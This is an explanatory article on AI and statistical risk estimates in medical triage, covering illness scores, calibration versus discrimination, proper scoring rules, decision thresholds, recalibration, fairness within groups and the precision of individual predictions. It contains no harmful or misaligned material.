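# Probability Estimates from AI in Medical Triage: Calibration, Precision and Honesty

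## What a predicted risk of death means in triage

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, or by expected benefit, when a hospital cannot treat everyone at once. Its best-known rule, to treat the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank, comes from Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s. Staff today can also use numbers, such as a points total on a chart, a percentage on a screen, or a chatbot's estimate that the chance of something serious is one in ten. These numbers influence who sees a doctor first, who gets an intensive care bed and when doctors end life support.

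### Where the numbers come in

In many American emergency departments, a nurse assigns each patient one of five levels on the Emergency Severity Index. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes a 2003 test in seven departments which showed that the levels track danger. The departments admitted 83% of patients at the most urgent level and 4% at the least urgent, and deaths within 60 days fell from 25% at the most urgent level to zero at the least. But the assigned level is often wrong. A 2023 audit by a Kaiser Permanente research network compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million visits with the care patients turned out to need, and found errors in 32.2% of visits. Most were over-triage, where the level was too urgent (28.9% of visits). Under-triage, where it was not urgent enough, occurred in 3.3% of visits and affected 176,131 people.

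In a pandemic or another disaster, intensive care beds and ventilators can run out, and official plans called crisis standards of care then guide how hospitals allocate them. A high predicted risk of death moves a patient forward in the emergency queue, but a plan that ranks patients by expected benefit may move the same patient back, because treatment looks less likely to save them. Overestimating the risk can therefore give a patient unneeded priority in the emergency department or deny them a bed in intensive care.

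A person at home may describe a symptom to a chatbot and ask whether to go to hospital, call a nurse or wait until morning. Basu lists chatbots, nurse lines and patient portals among the places where software now makes the first estimate of urgency. The decision to go or stay depends on whether the danger is high enough to justify the trip, not on how this person's risk compares with that of other patients.

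The numbers come from illness scores, prediction models and general language models. An illness score is a points total for how sick somebody is. The most widely used score for failing organs is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. Prediction models are formulas or programs that researchers fit to the records of past patients to produce a probability. One example is CRASH, a web tool for head injuries. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) enter the details of an imaginary 54-year-old and get a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. A single best guess like this is called a point estimate. General language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and have no special medical purpose, but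 they will give a probability when asked.

### A score is not a probability

SOFA's designers wanted to describe organ failure, not to predict its outcome, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. A score of 12 out of 24 therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of dying. We can give a risk of death for a score only after counting how many patients with that score died.

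*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports death rates for the score's first update in almost 30 years. In three pooled databases, 2,253 of the 22,085 patients who had 6 points on their first day died in intensive care (about 10%), as did 1,555 of the 3,975 who had 12 points (39%).

The conversion also changes with the version of the score. Under the old rules, patients with 12 points had a death rate of 32% in the same databases. When the researchers rescored 289,000 American patients, only 49% kept the same total. The conversion may also vary by place, since intensive care deaths ranged from 4% of patients in one of the study's ten databases to 20.5% in another. Sicker patients explain some of that spread, but a hospital that borrows a conversion table from elsewhere has to check it against its own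 death rates.

Urgency levels and coloured alerts are even further from a probability. Software that flags a patient as "high risk" has usually compared a number with a cut-off and then discarded the number. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object that such categories treat everyone within them as equally at risk and separate patients just above the cut-off from those just below it. They make an exception for emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate and a category tied to an instruction helps people act.

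### The group behind an individual risk

A predicted 30% risk of death describes a group of similar patients, since any one patient will either die or survive. For a five-year risk of 0.3, Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might ask the patient to picture 100 people with the same characteristics, of whom the model predicts that 70 will be alive in five years and 30 will have died. The model cannot predict which of the two groups the patient will be in.

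Moskowitz and Oeffinger (2014) take a stricter view in *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer*. They say that if a model returns 11%, it is a mistake to tell the patient that they personally have an 11% chance, because the estimate means that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease. They add that there might be 10 or 12 cases among another 100 such people. Chance can cause much more variation than that. If the true death rate is 30%, about 19 in 20 groups of 100 patients would have between 21 and 39 deaths.

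The harder problem is deciding what counts as "the same characteristics". Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. One can estimate it from the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, but matching on different facts changes the group and therefore the rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in 1866. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the choice of facts part of the definition of probability, treating every probability as the output of a method that first picks which facts about a situation to keep and then turns them into a number. Patients notice this problem too. In *'People like you?'*, an interview study of people with high blood pressure, about half doubted that a risk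 tool could apply to them, and many of these thought the people "similar to you" would not be similar enough.

In intensive care, two models can give the same patient very different risks of death. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews a comparison of two models of hospital death, APACHE II and MPM II, on 11,320 patients. Neither model was clearly better on the usual tests, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and shared only three (coma, blood creatinine and blood oxygen), so each compared the same patient with a different group of patients.

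Stern uses an example of six patients to show why a method's good test results do not prevent this. Three of the six will die. A method splits them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. There are nine ways to make such a split, and all score identically on every standard test. Yet each patient who dies is in the high-risk group in six of the nine splits, and each survivor is in it in three.

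Collecting more facts about Sam does not solve this problem. Dawid notes that as the list of facts grows, fewer people match Sam on all of them, until only Sam is left, and a group of one has no useful death rate.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) offers a partial solution. For example, there might be 1,000 patients to whom model A gives a much higher risk than model B, with A predicting 450 deaths and B predicting 200. At least one model must be wrong about this group. If 210 of the patients died, A was far off, and lowering its risks for them makes it more accurate overall. Roth and colleagues prove that a limited number of such corrections brings two models into agreement about nearly everyone. This weakens Stern's argument somewhat, because wide disagreement between two equally good models is a sign that someone could build a better one,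 provided both sides accept the same data. The proof does not show that the agreed probabilities are true, because no record of outcomes can distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where a coin toss settled each day's weather long ago. For the few people on whom the models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest extra time and a panel of experts, or the benefit of the doubt.

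Group figures are still useful. Dawid calls the death rate among people like Sam extremely helpful in practice, as long as nobody mistakes it for a fact about Sam alone. Höltgen explains that good probabilities can be used to predict how many events will happen, but not which ones. An intensive care unit can therefore add up its patients' risks to plan for the number of deaths, but an accurate total isn't enough to choose between two of those patients.

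### Right order, wrong numbers

Two properties of a set of predictions are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the outcome happens, so that of the patients with a stated risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 die. (It has formulas of its own, which can wait.)

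A model can have good discrimination (ranking patients correctly by risk) without good calibration (predicting risks that match actual death rates), or the reverse. For example, it could put groups of patients in exactly the right order but predict twice the actual risk for each group.

| Patients | True risk | Deaths to expect | Stated risk | Deaths the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 | 10% | 6 |
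| 20 | 20% | 4 | 40% | 8 |
| 20 | 45% | 9 | 90% | 18 |
| 100 in all | | 16 | | 32 |

The model predicts 32 deaths, but 16 people die. Its AUC is 0.78 with either the true risks or the doubled ones, because doubling every risk leaves the order of patients unchanged. (The AUC is below 1 even though the order of risk is perfect, because some low-risk patients die and some high-risk patients live.) Ranzani and colleagues report a similar AUC, 0.79, for the new SOFA score, so a model can have a respectable AUC even when its risks are wrong by a factor of two.

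The doubling does no harm if staff only need to know whom to see first, because the same 20 patients go to the front. It causes problems when decisions depend on a threshold, the probability at or above which someone acts. Suppose a hospital sends its emergency team to anyone with a risk of 30% or more. The team would visit 20 patients using the true risks, but 40 using the stated ones. A family that hears "90%" will expect a death, even though the patient is slightly more likely to live. The doubling can also mislead someone asking a chatbot, because they aren't being ranked against other patients and their decision depends only on whether the stated risk reaches a threshold.

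The right threshold for acting on a predicted risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so it cannot be chosen from statistics alone. Wynants and colleagues give an example from ovarian surgery. They score the harm of an unneeded operation at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, on a scale that reflects deaths and severe complications. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit, 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Surgeons who use it accept up to 16 unneeded operations for each cancer they find. In the same data, a threshold of 31% gave the fewest wrong labels, but it caught 88% of the cancers, compared with 98% at the 6% threshold. By the same reasoning, advice to go to an emergency department can be sound at quite a low risk. The calculation assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated. If they are double the true risks, a 6% threshold means acting at a true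 risk of 3%.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether a medical probability is "accurate" often mean different things by the word. One meaning is that the number is right on average, which can be checked by comparing stated risks with deaths in hospital records. But passing this test doesn't show that the predictions can distinguish between patients. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains half the time. Similarly, giving every intensive care patient in the SOFA-2 study a risk of 8.1%, the study's overall death rate, would be right on average.

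The estimate may also be imprecise for this patient. A model that learned from few similar patients can be far off for them even if it does well overall, so some tools print a range around the point estimate. The disagreement between APACHE II and MPM II is a separate source of doubt. It arises because the two models use different facts about the patient, so it would remain however much data each model had.

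An honest risk estimate, in the sense used here, is one where the figure a person reads matches the evidence the system has, regardless of any intention to deceive. A screen that shows 24.3% when the calculation behind it supports anything from a low risk to a high one gives false precision. There is more reason to doubt a figure from a language model, because a chatbot produces "30%" by the same process as the words around it, and the figure need not be based on any count of patients. It may still be a good estimate, since the training text includes a great deal of medicine, but only testing can establish that.

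## How calibration is measured, and why it rewards honest reporting

To test stated risks, researchers collect many predictions and compare them with the outcomes. They can do this for a fitted model, for the death rate attached to a SOFA score or for a percentage that a chatbot writes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

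### From averages to single patients

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the share of patients who had the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women awaiting surgery, its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23, so the predicted risks were too low on average. For the model in the previous section that doubled every risk, the ratio is 0.5 (16 observed deaths against 32 expected). A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others.

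Weak calibration adds a check on how widely the predictions spread. Researchers convert each stated risk to odds (a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4), take the logarithm and fit a straight line:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the stated risk

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so patients with high stated risks do better than predicted and patients with low ones do worse. A slope above 1 means the predictions stay too close to the average. To check the overall level, researchers fix b at 1 and estimate a alone. This calibration intercept should be 0, and a positive value means the stated risks are too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but its stated risks were too low overall. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so women with a stated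 risk of 10% had an actual risk of roughly 20%.

Moderate calibration, the sense used in the previous section, means that every stated risk matches how often the outcome happens. Researchers check it with a calibration curve, which plots observed against stated risk. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. To draw the curve, researchers either group patients by stated risk, often into tenths, or fit a smooth line. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. At the 8.1% death rate in the SOFA-2 study, reaching 200 deaths would take about 2,500 intensive care patients.

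The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a grouped curve in one number. It averages the absolute gap between stated and observed risk across the groups, weighting each group by its number of patients. The model with doubled risks had gaps of 5, 20 and 45 percentage points in groups of 60, 20 and 20 patients, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.16. The ECE changes with the choice of groups and doesn't show whether the stated risks were too high or too low.

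Strong calibration means that the stated risk is right for every combination of the facts a model uses. Nobody can check this in practice. If a model used 11 facts about each patient, and each fact had only four values, there would be about 4.2 million combinations, and most would have no patients. The model would also need to capture exactly how those facts relate to the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic" and advise against aiming for it. A realistic substitute is moderate calibration, with separate curves for the subgroups that matter most.

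The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping patients, is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived. Lower scores are better. A stated risk of 90% scores 0.81 if the patient survives and 0.01 if the patient dies. For the 100 patients in the earlier example, the true risks have an expected score of 0.110 and the doubled risks 0.160. Giving every patient the average risk of 16% would score 0.134. So despite its AUC of 0.78, the doubled model does worse on this measure than a model that can't tell patients apart.

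A Brier score depends on how common the outcome is, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them die but 0.09 when one in ten does. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.029 for a language model they trained to predict hospital deaths from clinical notes. The score was low mainly because few of the patients died, and the model's AUC was only 0.64. Brier scores are still useful for comparing models on the same patients.

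### A test on COVID-19 patients in London

The pandemic provided a clear example of how predictions can rank patients well by risk but give inaccurate probabilities. In *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) studied 74,944 adults treated for confirmed or suspected COVID-19 at 260 British hospitals between February and August 2020. They wanted to predict deterioration, defined as needing help with breathing, entering critical care or dying, which happened to 43% of the patients. The researchers built a model from 11 routine facts, such as age, blood oxygen and blood urea, using patients from eight regions. They then tested it and several older models on 8,239 patients from London, whose data they had not used to build the model.

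| Model | Outcome it was meant to predict | AUC for deterioration | Intercept (ideal 0) | Slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Deterioration | Deterioration | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 4C Mortality | Death | 0.68 | No probabilities | No probabilities |
| DL-Death | Death | 0.67 | 2.24 | 0.14 |
| DL-Poor | Deterioration | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

DL-Death ranked patients about as well as 4C Mortality, a points score from the same British research group as 4C Deterioration. DL-Death also gives each patient a probability, and these probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a slope of 0.14 (the ideal is 1). The AUC does not reflect this problem because it measures only ranking.

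Two patients with stated risks of 10% and 90% have stated odds that differ by a factor of 81. With a slope of 0.14, their actual odds differ by a factor of 81 to the power 0.14, or about 1.85. If 40 in 100 patients like the first deteriorated, about 55 in 100 like the second would. A doctor who trusted the model would send the first patient to an ordinary ward and prepare for the second to deteriorate, although their actual risks were not very different. With the 4C Deterioration slope of 0.96, the actual odds would differ by a factor of 68.

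The comparison is a little unfair to DL-Death, which was meant to predict death but was tested on deterioration. Deterioration is more common, which helps explain why the model's intercept was so high. DL-Poor gives a fairer comparison because it was meant to predict deterioration. Its intercept was much better, but its slope was just as bad. Slopes this low often come from overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data fits chance patterns in one set of patients and then makes extreme predictions about the next. Researchers developed both DL models in Wuhan, and testing them in London may also have contributed to the low slopes.

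The 4C Deterioration model had an advantage in the earlier test because its development data came from the same study and the same months as the test data. Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*. They applied the model to 76,588 patients from the second wave, when doctors were using corticosteroids and the share of patients who deteriorated had fallen to 37%. The calibration slope was 1.00 and the intercept was −0.04. They also tested 4C Mortality's predictions of death, after converting its points to death rates from earlier patients, and found an AUC of 0.78 and a slope of 1.09.

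Calibration varied around those averages. Across regions, the intercept for 4C Mortality ranged from −0.15 to 0.41. At the top of that range, a stated risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 27%. In the first London test, 4C Deterioration was right on average for London as a whole, but it gave risks that were too low for people who had caught the virus in hospital (an intercept of 0.32).

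### How a wrong number changes a decision

The previous section set the threshold for acting at harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the reasoning behind this formula, which comes from the work of the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and compares the expected results of treating and not treating. Let p be the probability that a patient needs the treatment, B the benefit of treating someone who needs it and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment has an average net benefit of pB − (1 − p)H. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than H/B, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(H + B).

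If a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as a needless visit from the emergency team, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The calculation also works in reverse, from a threshold to the ratio behind it. An American guideline recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, calculate that this threshold implies the benefit to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm to someone who wouldn't. People can reasonably disagree about such ratios. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries about surgery for ovarian tumours, the thresholds they considered acceptable ranged from 5% to 40%.

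A threshold works as intended only if the predicted risks near it are calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two British models of cardiovascular risk on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while the NICE version of the Framingham model had a slightly better AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. With NICE Framingham, a 20% threshold would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 selected with QRISK2.

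Net benefit puts a value on such differences. It counts the patients whom a model rightly selects and subtracts the ones it wrongly selects, after scaling the mistakes by the harm-to-benefit ratio that the threshold t implies:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX selected 578 of the 894 women for advanced surgery, and 414 of these had cancer. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44, while operating on everyone would give 0.43. Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours the bigger operation but missed 20 cancers. At this threshold, avoiding nine unnecessary operations counts as much as finding one cancer, so sparing the 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers. After subtracting the 20 missed, the gain is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among the 894 women.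 Since people disagree about the threshold, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference".

The model with doubled risks shows how miscalibration can do harm. At a 30% threshold, an emergency team using the true risks would visit 20 patients, of whom 9 would die, for a net benefit of 0.043. Using the doubled risks, it would visit 40 patients, of whom 13 would die, and the net benefit would fall to 0.014. At a 50% threshold, the team should visit nobody, because no patient's true risk is above 45%. With the doubled risks, it would still visit 20 patients, for a net benefit of −0.02, so the hospital would do better without the model.

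Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model is better than treating nobody if the outcome rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody if the rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold. A model with moderate calibration meets both conditions, apart from chance variation. A model without it may still meet both, as ADNEX did.

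The checks also show why a threshold for one action doesn't carry over to another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts hospital death among patients in intensive care for brain injury and disease. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. The high-risk label could still be a good prompt for closer monitoring. But using it to limit treatment would pass Hoessly's first check only if giving up on a patient who would have survived were less than half as bad as prolonging treatment for one who would die. Hardly anyone would accept that ratio, and the paper warns against using the model this way.

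### Repairing the numbers

If a model ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks, a hospital can recalibrate it using the outcomes of its own patients. Changing the intercept shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount, which corrects the overall level. Also changing the slope widens or narrows the spread of the log odds. This two-number method dates from 1958 and is still the most common. For DL-Death, it would turn stated risks of 10% and 90% into something like 40% and 55%. The new figures would look less impressive, but people could rely on them, and the AUC would stay the same.

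More flexible methods bend the calibration curve instead of shifting and tilting it, so they can correct a model that is too high in the middle of its range and too low at the ends. With few patients, they can also fit noise. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’*, about a model for surgical patients, reports that after a flexible recalibration, all the intercepts at other hospitals were close to zero. The slopes for hospital death were nearly perfect (0.98 to 0.99), but some slopes for complications were as low as 0.48, so those risks were right on average but far too extreme.

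Mishra and colleagues prove that, among versions of a model that rank patients in the same order, a version has the highest net benefit at a given threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. They therefore propose giving more weight to patients near the threshold during recalibration. This makes sense for a model that triggers one specific action, but much less for a number that families will read, because they may care about the difference between 60% and 90% even if no hospital rule depends on it.

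Researchers disagree about whether to recalibrate a model before finding out what went wrong. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) criticise the general advice to update a model whenever its calibration is poor, quoting the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues as an example. They imagine a cancer model from hospital A that gives wrong risks at hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading method, the original model will soon be right and the recalibrated one wrong, even at B. They also doubt that every hospital can check a model's calibration locally, since about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds.

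Swaminathan and colleagues' case for understanding a model's error before correcting it is strongest when the cause lies in the hospital rather than the patients. Suppose a model predicts 10 deaths in a unit and 15 people die. The patients may have been sicker in ways the model missed, or the care may have been worse. Raising the model's intercept corrects the predicted total either way, but if the care was worse, it also makes the unit's fault part of each patient's prognosis. Under a plan that ranks patients by expected benefit, those patients could lose their place to others. Still, a unit in the middle of an epidemic can't wait for a full investigation while it gives families figures it knows are wrong. It can correct the figures now and look for the cause afterwards, and Swaminathan and colleagues accept that even a partial understanding is enough to guide an adjustment.

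### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for women, for older people or for an ethnic minority. An obvious standard of fairness is that a stated 40% should mean 40% in every group. Another is that the model should make mistakes equally often in every group. The two standards conflict when groups have different death rates, as in this example with a threshold of 30%:

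| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk 10% | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 40 patients, 4 deaths |
| Stated risk 40% | 20 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 24 deaths |
| Deaths the model misses | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Survivors it selects needlessly | 12 of 84 (14%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |

The stated risks are exactly right in both groups, but the model misses half the deaths in group A and only a seventh of those in group B. It also selects far more of group B's survivors.

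Estimates that are calibrated in two groups can have equal error rates at a single threshold, but not at every threshold unless the groups have the same death rate or the predictions are perfect. Suppose the same share of dying patients in each group received an estimate of 40%, and the same share of survivors in each group did too. The group with the higher overall death rate would then also have a higher death rate among its 40% patients, so the estimate would be wrong for at least one group.

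When people will read a risk estimate, calibration within groups should come first, because equalising the errors by changing the estimate would mean telling some patients a false risk. A hospital could instead set different thresholds for the two groups, but it would then be treating the same mistake as worse in one group than in the other, and would have to defend that openly. Better predictors are less contentious because they reduce both kinds of error.

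Calibration within groups also has a drawback. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for one ethnic group amounts to adding race to the formula, which is hard to justify without a causal reason.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

So far, the question has been whether a number is right. A scoring rule also affects which number a forecaster has reason to report. Suppose a forecaster believes that a patient's risk of death is q and reports p. If the patient dies, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)², and if the patient survives, it is p². The penalty that the forecaster should expect is

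q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second form follows from multiplying out the first. Its last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting exactly what they believe. Reporting a 30% risk as 10% adds 0.04 to that penalty.

Statisticians call a measure proper if nobody can expect to beat the correct probabilities on it, and many familiar measures are improper. If the penalty were the absolute rather than the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, the expected penalty for a patient with true risk q would be q + (1 − 2q)p. For any risk below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0, so the best strategy would be to tell all those patients that they were in no danger. The percentage of patients whom a model classifies correctly is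 also improper unless the threshold is 50%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score improved but its classification accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the original version, whose probabilities were worse.

The ECE has a different weakness. A calibrated forecaster who reports honestly gets a perfect score of zero, but so does one who gives every patient the average risk. The ECE therefore can't reward forecasters for reporting what they know about a particular patient.

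Some developers may want a model that errs on the side of safety, and might count missed deaths ten times as heavily. The expected penalty becomes 10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Setting its slope with respect to p to zero gives 10q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, and so the best report is

p = 10q/(10q + 1 − q)

A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% should now report 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. A 1% risk becomes 9%, and a 30% risk becomes 81%. Developers commonly train models with logarithmic penalties, which lead to the same formula if they weight deaths tenfold. Wang and colleagues train their models with a loss that weights the two outcomes differently, a common choice when one outcome is rare. Any such weighting pulls the stated risks away from the actual death rates unless a later step corrects them.

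Lowering the threshold for action has the same effect as inflating the risks. If a missed death is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on honest risks is 1/11, or about 9%. Acting on the inflated risks at a threshold of 50% selects the same patients. Inflation causes errors when people take the inflated figure at face value and add their own caution. A doctor who acts at a stated 9% would be acting at a true risk of about 1%, as if a missed death were a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

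Other people also use the probability to make different decisions. Given the inflated estimate, a manager who plans beds would expect 34 deaths where 5 will occur, and a family would hear that their father has a one in three chance of dying when it is one in twenty. Under a disaster plan that ranks patients by expected benefit, he could be denied a ventilator because of the same inflated estimate. Neither overestimating nor underestimating the risk is safe for all these uses. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that decision theory treats the consequences of mistakes as a separate input from the probability. Caution should go into the threshold for acting, where people can see and debate it, rather than into the probability.

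### What honesty requires beyond calibration

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Doctors and hospitals also care about upset families, lawsuits and their reputations, and no scoring rule removes those pressures. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster has shared what they know. If a doctor has good reason to put a patient's risk of death at 60%, quoting the 8% death rate for intensive care as a whole hides the truth, because an honest estimate uses the relevant evidence available.

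A triage tool should also disclose what evidence is missing. In the second-wave test of the 4C models, 46% of patients had no record of whether a chest X-ray showed signs of infection, one of the 11 facts used in the deterioration model. Knight and colleagues filled such gaps with statistical estimates, which is sound practice in research. At the bedside, though, a risk based on an assumed X-ray result looks the same as one based on a real result unless the screen marks the difference. The tool should also disclose how past treatment decisions may affect its estimates. Gupta and colleagues note that older patients who deteriorated were more likely to die than to enter critical care, and that doctors' decisions about how far to escalate treatment may partly explain this. An older patient's high estimated risk of death may therefore include the effect of past decisions to limit treatment for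 similar patients, and a family deciding whether to limit treatment should know that.

Deliberately misstating a risk is harder to defend than not giving a number. Doctors may be tempted to lower a high risk to offer comfort, or to raise a modest one to avoid being accused of missing a death. Both habits also cause people to misread honest numbers. Once families suspect that doctors soften bad news, they will take an honest 60% to mean 80%.

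Doctors should lower a grim estimate only when they have evidence that it is too high, though there are serious reasons for wanting to soften one. It can cause distress, it may be wrong, and it may lead people to give up treatment too early. The possibility of error only justifies correcting the number. The brain-injury model above somewhat overpredicted deaths in its highest-risk range, so a doctor with evidence of this should lower a stated 95%, whether or not the family would find that comforting. Lowering a sound estimate deprives people of information they may need to decide whether to continue a painful treatment or when to call relatives home. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar point about fertility treatment, where an inflated chance of a birth gives false hope to couples already under stress. A doctor can still be kind in choosing when to give the number, who is present and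 how to explain it.

Withholding a number from someone who doesn't want it is different from giving them a false one, because it leaves them with no false belief. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose family had heard from a consultant that the chance of survival was 70%. Looking back, this person wondered how reliable the figure could have been and called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in any prediction, but accepted that some patients and parents would rather not have the extra information and left that choice to them. This is one person's testimony, but the two positions are compatible, because patients can decline information that clinicians have a duty to offer. Riley and colleagues don't want uncertainty shown to every patient by default.

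The right not to know has limits. Staff have to ask what the person wants, because a guess that someone couldn't bear the number reflects the doctor's preference, not the patient's. Someone who declines a figure also shouldn't be left thinking it was a good one. The right is weaker for a surrogate, who is deciding about another person's life. A daughter who can't face hearing her father's chances is entitled not to hear them, but if the decision about his ventilator depends on them, someone willing to hear them should make that decision with her or in her place.

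## How precise an estimate for one patient can be

A family told of a 59% risk doesn't know what will happen to the patient, and may also wonder whether the figure could just as easily have been 45% or 75%. Statisticians call doubt about the outcome aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) and doubt about the risk itself epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge).

Records of more patients can make a risk estimate more precise without showing who will die, just as more tosses of a bent coin can narrow the doubt about its chance of heads without showing how the next toss will land. If the bent coin lands heads in two of its first four tosses, the best estimate is 50%, but the true chance could easily be 20% or 80%. A fair coin also has a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody can improve on that figure. What counts as chance also depends on which facts a model uses, since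 a new blood test may make it possible to predict outcomes that had looked random.

### A different sample gives a different number

If researchers had built their model on another sample of patients, of the same size and from the same hospitals, it would have given the same patient a different risk estimate. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured this instability with simulated patients whose true risks they had set. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 patients each, built a model on each sample and applied all 1,000 models to one person with a true risk of about 50%. The predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With samples of 5,000, the predictions stayed within about 10 percentage points of the true risk.

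The average prediction across the population varied much less. Even with samples of 100, it was between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. Calibration curves also became stable at a moderate sample size, while predictions for individuals still varied widely. A model can therefore pass the usual tests and still give one patient an estimate that depends heavily on which records the researchers happened to have.

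Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true risks, and researchers usually have only one sample. The bootstrap gets around this by treating that sample as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend a procedure that works like this for a data set of 500 patients:

1. Build the model on the 500 patients and record its prediction for each of them.
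2. Draw 500 patients at random from the same records, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every choice that went into the original, including how the developers selected facts and tuned the software.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each of the original 500 patients.
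5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. For each patient, sort the predictions and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% uncertainty interval.

Step 3 repeats the selection of facts as well as the fitting of their weights, because another sample might have led the developers to select different facts. Riley and Collins cite an early study in which intervals that allowed for this were markedly wider than those from refitting the weights alone.

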